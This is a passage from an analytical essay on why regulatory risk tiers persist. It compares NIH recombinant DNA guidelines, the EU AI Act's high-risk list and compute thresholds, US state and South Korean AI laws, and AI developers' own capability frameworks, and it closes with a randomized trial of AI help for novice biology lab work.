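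The 2004 move also lasted only five years. In the decision rule, t is the time a new tier will stay in force, so officials who expect a successor to reverse a change should count fewer years of benefit. If the invented drug's new tier lasted five years instead of 20, the expected loss from staying would fall from $600 million to $150 million. That is slightly less than the cost of moving, so officials should keep the drug in its current tier even though the evidence is the same.

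### The recombinant DNA guidelines

American rules on genetic engineering changed more often than Britain's classification of cannabis, and nearly always in the same direction. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to insert genes from one species into the cells of another, usually a bacterium. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards.

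In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, which required airtight cabinets that scientists could reach into only through built-in gloves. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment to a level, banned some experiments outright, and required specially weakened bacteria for others.

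The first assignments were largely guesswork. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the drafting committee succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

About 80 percent of the experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists how the rules changed.

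| In force or published | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | NIH lowers containment for many experiments, exempts the least risky and adds a procedure for amendments |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for some K-12 experiments, and many K-12 researchers no longer have to notify it |
| November 1980 | NIH lowers containment for more experiments and simplifies notification again |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts K-12 experiments |
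| April 1982 | NIH reorganises the guidelines but keeps them mandatory for institutions it funds |

Within about five years, then, NIH had removed its containment rules from the most common kind of experiment.

### Why NIH could revise them

NIH promised in its 1976 guidelines to revise them frequently but did not set out how. Fredrickson thought they clearly needed changes within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while NIH dealt with hearings, lawsuits and an environmental review. The first revision added a procedure that let anyone propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an advisory committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and the NIH director decided.

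After that, according to Talbot, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. The agency and the subject were the same before and after the change, so this is fairly good evidence that the procedure mattered. But the evidence of safety had also grown by then, so NIH might have moved faster anyway.

NIH also kept control of the rules because Congress didn't legislate. Members introduced at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none became law. If Congress had written the containment levels into a statute, as it did with the export status of satellites, NIH could not have exempted K-12 on its own.

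The guidelines could easily have become a trap like the one Mikos describes for Schedule I. Fredrickson (1991) observed in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists needed to run the restricted experiments to find out whether the restrictions were necessary. Scientists avoided the trap partly by studying K-12 itself. British researchers had already tested whether it could survive in the human gut and pass on its genes, and presented their results at Asilomar.

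Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had argued in 1974 for tighter restrictions, later told NIH that experiments had convinced him K-12 posed no danger to people. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Opponents sued to stop another study of the risks, but in March 1978 a court refused to block it.

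Some of the reassurance came from consulting different people. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who recalled that most early researchers had very little training in microbiology. Fredrickson regretted that the guidelines' drafters had not consulted more experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. To that extent, the first tiers were already too strict when NIH adopted them.

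Britain's cannabis advisers were also experts inside the process, and they reviewed the drug three times in six years. But ministers could overrule them. The drug's risks were also much harder to test than whether a bacterium survives in the gut, because nobody could ethically give teenagers cannabis for years to see how many developed schizophrenia.

### The scientists' interest in the result

Critics of the guidelines objected that the people judging the danger of the experiments also wanted to do them. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, recorded several versions of this complaint. In August 1975, 48 biologists petitioned NIH, saying that a draft set much lower safety standards than the Asilomar meeting had accepted. Another critic called an early draft "tailored to fit particular experiments that are already on the drawing boards". NIH's main purpose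 was to promote biomedical research, which conflicted with regulating it.

Scientists also lobbied against the bills in Congress and circulated reports of low risk as soon as they had them, sometimes in draft. Wright's *Molecular Politics* treats the policy as the outcome of a struggle among interest groups, including corporations and scientists. On this view, the experiments alone can't explain the loosening.

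There are good replies to part of this. Only a few of the original committee members worked with recombinant DNA, and scientists had themselves proposed the 1974 pause, against their immediate interest. NIH also required anyone who wanted looser rules to show that each change presented "no significant risk to health or the environment". The infection experts who gave the strongest reassurance probably had less to gain from the new technique than the molecular biologists did. The rules also loosened in Britain, where the equivalent committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers.

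NIH also broadened its committee, from 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public health or the environment. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a reasonable but slow way to offset the scientists' interest. The change came too late to answer the complaint about the first revision, because the older committee had drafted that revision. But the broader committee was in place when NIH exempted K-12 in 1981. After two prominent biologists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, the committee voted 17 to 3 in 1982 to keep them mandatory.

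The scientists' interest was also useful because it made the harm from overly strict rules hard to ignore. They knew exactly which experiments they couldn't do, whereas a patient rarely knows which treatment a drug's schedule has delayed. Some of the scientists' colleagues sat on the committee, so NIH heard about this harm as well as the possible harm from rules that were too loose.

By 1983, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot, an NIH official, reported that nobody had demonstrated any hazard. This is strong evidence that NIH was right to loosen the rules, but much weaker evidence that the same committee would have tightened them in time if K-12 had turned out to be dangerous.

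## AI risk tiers in law

The European Union's AI risk tiers, unlike the American rules on recombinant DNA, are set by a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. But the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, revise parts of the tiers without a new law. By December 2026, neither the list of high-risk uses nor the compute threshold that puts the largest models in a stricter tier had changed. The EU had changed other parts of the Act by passing a second law.

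### How the Act sorts AI

The EU AI Act classifies most AI systems by their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, describes four categories of risk.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Main consequence |
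|---|---|---|
| Banned | Practices named in Article 5, such as most emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use a system for this |
| High-risk | AI safety components of regulated products, and uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and checks before sale |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems | Companies must disclose that AI is involved |
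| Minimal risk | Everything else | Almost no duties |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models with "high impact capabilities" | Developers must test the models, reduce serious risks and report incidents |

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and lists specific uses within each. A hiring tool that fits none of the listed uses is outside the high-risk tier, even though employment is one of the eight areas.

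For general-purpose models, the Act relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is therefore only a proxy for capability, whereas the old export limits on computers used speed itself as the criterion. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the tier by its own decision.

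The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide which models count as general-purpose at all. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute.

### Who may change what

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
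| A listed high-risk use | The Commission, subject to a veto | Every year |
| One of the eight areas | Parliament and Council, by new law | By August 2028, then every four years |
| A ban | Parliament and Council, by new law | Every year |
| The exemptions for listed uses | The Commission, subject to a veto | Only the general review due by August 2029 |
| The compute figure | The Commission, subject to a veto | Only the general review due by August 2029 |

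The dates come from the European Commission's *Article 112*. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can veto a change within three months or extend that period by another three.

These steps are the same for adding a use to the list and for removing one, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets a different test for each. To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To remove one, the Commission must find that it no longer poses "any significant risks" and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

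Some uses would fail both the test for being added to the list and the test for being removed from it. For example, if risk is scored from 0 to 100, a score above 20 counts as significant, and the least risky listed use scores 50, then a use that scores 35 is not risky enough to add, but would be too risky to remove if it were already listed. It keeps whichever status lawmakers first gave it, even if the Commission reviews it every year and measures its risk perfectly.

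Under Article 7, the criteria depend on whether a use is already on the list. This complicates the definition of a sticky tier, which assumes that officials would apply one set of criteria to a fresh case. Caution about removing uses is sensible, because people may lose protection they rely on. But the difference between the criteria for adding and removing uses also keeps moderately risky uses off the list, where caution would suggest adding them.

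On a strict reading of "no longer", a use whose risk lawmakers overestimated from the start could also fail the test for removal, because it has not become safer. The Commission seems to read the clause more generously, since its review describes the test as whether a use still poses "a high risk of harm", which is easier to satisfy than the clause as written.

It is also unclear when the Commission may start changing the list. Its five-year authority to do so dates from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. But Article 7, which grants this power, is in the part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 December 2027. If that date is right, the EU delayed the power to correct the list along with the duties for systems on it, and only 20 months of the first five-year period would remain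 when the power takes effect.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

The company that sells the system decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment, which national authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

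The rules for revising the exemptions favour stricter treatment. When there is concrete and reliable evidence, the Commission may add an exemption, but it must delete one if protection requires it. The Commission was supposed to publish classification guidelines by February 2026. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, drafts appeared around the same time as the final amendment.

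### Challenging a model's tier

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue then that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and the model stays in the systemic-risk tier if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

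A different rule applies when the Commission has designated a model by its own decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months and, if that fails, after another six. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The developer therefore can't use this route to argue that the Commission misread the original evidence, although it can go to court. After six months, the developer may already have replaced the model.

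### The first yearly review

The Commission delivered its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Most of the evidence was a year old by then. The Commission had questioned national governments in May and June 2025, received 547 responses to a public consultation that summer, and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025.

The Commission recommended no change to the high-risk list. Many governments had told it that changes would be premature, but about a fifth of those who answered the consultation wanted uses added or extended, or raised the possibility of new areas. The Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied, so the consultation is poor evidence of how many supported the list.

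The Commission selected about 30 percent of the incidents for closer study, and a third of those, or roughly 380, probably belonged to the eight high-risk areas. A "considerable number" of them fell within an area but matched no specific use on the list. Many of these involved political disinformation.

One government and several other respondents raised another gap, chatbots that offer emotional support. The Commission accepted that most fit none of the listed uses. It pointed to other protections, such as the ban on harmful manipulation and the rules for medical devices, and decided to keep monitoring these chatbots.

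The Commission waited mainly because the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so nobody had experience with them. That is a good reason not to judge whether the duties work, but a weaker one for not adding a use to the high-risk list, because an unlisted chatbot can hurt someone whether or not the rules on hiring software are in force. The Commission's other, better reason was that its incident database relied mostly on news coverage, and the summaries were often too short to show what had happened.

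Postponing the high-risk duties also delays the experience the Commission wants before it revises the list. Schedule I similarly held back research on marijuana, but the evidence on AI is missing because the duties have not yet taken effect.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

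It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans cover a system built for another purpose only if it can readily produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. They have applied since 2 December 2026.

A ban requires a new law, which is in theory the slowest kind of change, but this one passed quickly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and that the Council introduced it in March 2026, while Parliament added a similar one. Both had agreed the final law by early July. The Commission's review, which concluded that the existing bans did not cover such systems, came out about two months after the Council had acted. The review clause probably mattered less than the political conditions. A bill was already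 under way, the victims were easy to identify, and few politicians would have wanted to defend the product.

The amendment did not change Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, or Articles 7, 51, 52 and 112. It did change the boundary of the high-risk tier for products. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act under which the EU's machinery law will set most of the AI requirements. Tracking only Annex III would miss both changes, much as counting the drugs moved between schedules misses the redefinition of hemp.

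Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is fair for the listed uses, which will face the same rules later, but less fair for machinery and the new bans.

The compute threshold has drawn more criticism but has not changed either. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The criteria for designating individual models were not a priority, as Bertuzzi (2026) also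 reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

By April the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold in the text was still 10²⁵ in September. A change adopted after that would normally still have been in its three-month veto period in early December.

### American states and South Korea

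American state laws on the most powerful AI models classify companies more than they classify uses. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses both a list of sensitive areas and a compute threshold.

| Law | What sets the tier | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature, advised every year by the state's Department of Technology |
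| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests | The legislature. A new state office will report every year |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Being a "large frontier developer" | The legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use in a "high-impact" area such as healthcare or hiring and, separately, training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP | The government, by decree, for the compute figure and for new areas. The National Assembly, for removing an area named in the Act |

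California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

California's yearly advice, first due by January 2027, is the closest of these to the EU's yearly review, but the department can only recommend a new definition, and legislators can ignore it. The European Commission can change its compute figure but hasn't. South Korea's government can also change its figure, because the number is in a decree rather than the Act.

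In South Korea, the government can add a high-impact area by itself, but it needs the legislature to remove one that the Act names. In the EU, the same body decides whether to add a use to the list or remove one, and only the tests for the two decisions differ.

Unlike every other criterion here, the revenue test changes a company's tier when its sales grow, without an official having to decide anything. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A small company with a very capable model gets the lighter duties, and a large one keeps the stricter duties even if its models fall behind.

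### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The larger figure, 10²⁶ operations, began as a placeholder in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to decide which developers must report to the government on their models. Until the department did so, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no known model had reached. The department proposed a rule but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

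The smaller figure came from the negotiations over the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes how Parliament and the Council added one. Negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The Commission said this would capture the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

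The EU set its compute threshold just below the amount used to train the best models of the time, and the US set its just above. Nobody knew how much compute makes a model dangerous, so neither threshold was based on that.

| Date | Text | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order | 10²⁶ |
| December 2023 | Agreement on the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million |
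| January 2025 | US export rule on model weights, later dropped | 10²⁶ |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ |
| January 2026 | South Korea's decree | 10²⁶ |

Only one or two models exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold when the EU chose it. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. Far fewer exceed 10²⁶. Outside estimates put a handful above that level in 2025, including xAI's Grok 4, and the number has almost certainly grown. All these counts are rough because companies seldom publish their training compute. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would give a firmer count for Europe.

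### Too low or too high

Critics who agree that 10²⁵ is out of date can still disagree about which way to move it. Suppose that better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. Both rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates. After three years, the figure that tracks a fixed level of ability would be

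10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

and the figure that tracks the most advanced models would be

10²⁵ × 4³ = 6.4 × 10²⁶

These differ by a factor of about 1,700. Someone worried about what a GPT-4-level model can do should want a lower threshold, while someone who wants to regulate only the leading developers should want a higher one.

The Act's wording supports a higher threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones and requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art". On that reading, a model just above 10²⁵ no longer has high impact capabilities, and its tier is out of date. But the existence of better models doesn't make it harmless, and the Commission may be reluctant to release dozens of models from testing duties that it has only been able to enforce since August 2026.

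### Anchoring, coordination or convenience

Lawmakers in California, New York and South Korea all chose exactly 10²⁶, which looks more like copying than like an estimate biased by anchoring. The Europeans had also seen the American number, but only weeks later they chose one ten times smaller.

Coordination between states explains part of the pattern. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025 with a test based on training cost. The final version replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue test so that companies would face similar rules in both states. But New York's bill already contained the threshold of 10²⁶ operations before California enacted SB 53, so this alignment can't explain the compute figure.

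Convenience seems the best explanation for the figure itself. Companies already knew it, lawyers had already defined it, and a legislator who proposed 3 × 10²⁶ would have had to justify the difference without good evidence. The figure covered no known model in 2023 but several by the time California adopted it, so lawmakers who were coordinating on how strict to be would have had reason to adjust it.

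Anchoring may still have played a part, for instance by making other powers of ten seem extreme. California's first yearly recommendation could help distinguish the explanations. If the state adopts a new figure and the others soon follow, they care about matching each other. If the others keep 10²⁶, they may not want to reopen the question.

### What carries over from drugs, devices and exports

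Fixed numbers go out of date for AI as they did for computers, and probably faster. American officials kept raising their computer limit, but the EU hasn't raised its figure in three years, even though the Commission can also act without a new law and two large governments wanted a change on behalf of their companies. Perhaps the companies were not losing much yet, since the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026.

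As with earlier technologies, workload also makes it harder for AI regulators to revisit old classifications. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers to do so were about to begin. The staff have to examine a constant stream of new models, and reviewing old classifications takes time from that work.

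Unlike a strict drug schedule, a strict AI tier produces evidence, because companies have to test their products and report incidents. Companies in the lightest tier hold most of the data on how people use their systems but have to report almost nothing. This suggests that a mistaken AI tier is more likely to last if it is too lax than if it is too strict. The AI Office has begun to collect information from developers of general-purpose models, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company whose companion app builds on someone else's model and has no listed use receives no similar requests, except under other laws.

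Long delays affecting a single product matter less than mistakes in the criteria, because companies replace models within months. Older products in the EU are an exception. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Medical devices on the market in 1976 had a similar exemption. Software makers update their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid large improvements. However, a new AI product can't inherit the exemption by resembling an old one, as new hip implants could.

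General-purpose models can change uses quickly, which pills and implants seldom do. A company can take a model that drafts emails and use it to rank job applicants the same afternoon. The model's own tier stays the same because it depends on the model's capabilities. Under the Act, the company that turns the product to a high-risk use becomes responsible for the resulting system, and the original provider must help with documents and testing. But the provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The responsible company may then lack the evidence it needs to comply.

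### For and against a closed list

Some critics think the AI Act's list covers too little. People who suggested additions to the Commission named tenant screening, debt collection and car insurance, all of which can affect someone's life as much as some uses already listed. A closed list also gives companies a reason to describe a product as something that isn't on it. A chatbot sold for "wellbeing" may avoid the rules for medical devices, even if its customers use it as a therapist.

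Raposo, by contrast, objects that the Act burdens high-risk systems too heavily. Both objections can be right, because a category of thousands of different products will include some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones.

The alternative to a fixed list is a general test that classifies any system posing a serious risk as high-risk. Each company would then have to predict how a regulator would judge its product, and a small authority would have to settle the disputes. With a fixed list, a company can usually find out its duties before it starts building. The list also limits how much officials can favor companies that lobby well, and gives courts something definite to apply. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation did not ask to remove any listed use, though that total includes those who skipped the question.

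The AI Act tries to combine fixed areas with a list of uses that the Commission can revise. Companion chatbots may show how much the Commission can change. Even if the evidence of harm becomes strong, it can add them to the list only by fitting them into one of the eight areas, and none of those is about friendship or emotional support. Otherwise Parliament and the Council would have to create a new area. The first review of the areas is due in August 2028.

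## Capability tiers set by AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also sort them into tiers by how dangerous their abilities are. Some American states now require large developers to publish the frameworks that define these tiers, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them without public comment or legislative approval. If tiers last mainly because the procedure for changing them is slow, these should change easily.

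The frameworks that set capability tiers change over time. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, including five times between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any revision, and the board must approve it in consultation with a trust that helps oversee the company.

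### What a threshold triggers

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

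At the lower threshold, Anthropic applies safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it plans safeguards that are at least as strong and cover more uses.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The April 2025 version did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical models, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical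 capability levels" and also ties them to security and release measures.

The burden of proof in these frameworks favours caution. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a capability threshold, a requirement that replaced a fixed set of tests. If they can't make that case, the model gets the stronger safeguards.

### A record of changes

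The table separates decisions about particular models from changes to criteria or duties.

| Date | What the company did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating an early form of AI autonomy as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and adds a threshold for AI research ability | Criteria, looser and stricter |
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthens the interval between full assessments from three months to six | Duties, looser |
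| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Criteria, stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework | Criteria, looser |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand | Duties, looser |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | New model in a higher tier |
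| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | New model in a higher tier |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a level for harmful manipulation | Criteria, stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its promises to delay development depend on its competitors | Duties, looser |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its higher biology threshold | Criteria, direction unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its AI research threshold | Criteria, narrower on one point |
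| August 2026 | OpenAI says it can't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model | New model, possibly in a higher tier |
| September 2026 | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower biology threshold | New model in an existing tier |
| November 2026 | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not reached the higher one | New model kept out of a higher tier |

No developer is publicly known to have moved a model to a lower tier, and none of these entries records a change to a model that was already on sale. In each case, a company was classifying a new model for the first time, and put it in the same tier as its predecessors or a stricter one. When companies replace their models within months, they have little to gain from reclassifying an old one. A weaker new model can still start in a lower tier. In October 2025, Anthropic released the smaller Claude Haiku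 4.5 under lighter safeguards than its larger models had.

Anthropic has also made it harder to loosen the safeguards at its lower biology threshold by promising to keep them "equally or more robust" over time, whatever later evidence shows about the risk. The company could delete that promise in another revision, but would have to do so publicly.

### Acting when risk can't be ruled out

Anthropic said it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses similar reasoning about Astra. OpenAI published it a day after reaching its conclusion. By contrast, the DEA took eight months to act on the health department's recommendation about hydrocodone.

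The main advantage of letting a company set its own tiers is speed, and the main disadvantage is that the company can loosen the duties before they begin to bind. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it. It plausibly argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to get past the filters than to steal the model. But the people who judged this argument worked for Anthropic, which would have had to pay for the extra security.

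Lengthening the testing interval from three months to six raises the same difficulty. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of tests three days late, and explains that rushing had made the tests worse. Six months may well be a better interval, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company learned from experience or simply relaxed a rule it had broken.

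The biology judgments of 2026 are harder to assess because Anthropic had changed the criteria. In May it rewrote the higher threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the new version. The earlier threshold, introduced in March 2025, concerned substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, while the current one concerns whether a model can stand in for a leading specialist. A model could provide that help without being able to replace such a specialist, so one would have to judge Mythos 5.2 under both versions to know whether the rewrite affected the result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

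Companies can also reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it would handle the risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Neither company needed the other's agreement or a regulator's approval to make its change.

### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this with two narrower promises about "highly capable" models:

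- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are as good.

That leaves out the case where at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not promise to.

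Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, because the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. But a pause would also hurt a company's business most when a careless competitor continued, so Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the situation where it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so the change rested on a forecast about competition and did not require any new finding that the models were safer.

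The remaining promises also depend on a threshold that Anthropic has found difficult to define. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a measure that combines computing power and better methods. If that measure normally grows ninefold in a year, double speed means two years' growth in one:

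9 × 9 = 81-fold

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is not met if AI merely prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, since two threefold gains multiply to ninefold, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is likely to stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sensible, but it means that AI could be doing much of the research without triggering either promise to delay.

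Anthropic has accepted some duties before its models crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but said it was becoming difficult and subjective to rule out that a model had crossed it. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

These frameworks have been easier to revise because changing them takes few procedural steps. Export-control entries changed quickly when the executive could act alone and a large industry was losing money. A developer that sets its own tiers both pays to comply with a duty and decides whether to loosen it, so it faces less resistance when it has reason to do so.

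### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet but not AI.

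The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at almost every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

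This is unusually direct evidence about Anthropic's lower threshold. The participants resembled the people the threshold describes, and the models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 a month before the trial began. One could reasonably ask whether Anthropic should have moved that model back down because of the result.

The answer depends mostly on the burden of proof. Nine people completed the core sequence, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the odds of success, each was about twice as likely to come from the AI group. The chance of exactly four is then

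no difference: 126 × (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.25

doubled odds: 126 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.10

Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now put the chance of doubling at about 29 percent. This result would leave Opus 4 in whichever tier it started in. A company that strengthens safeguards only after evidence of substantial help would have no reason to do so, and one that relaxes them only after ruling out such help would find a 29 percent chance far too high.

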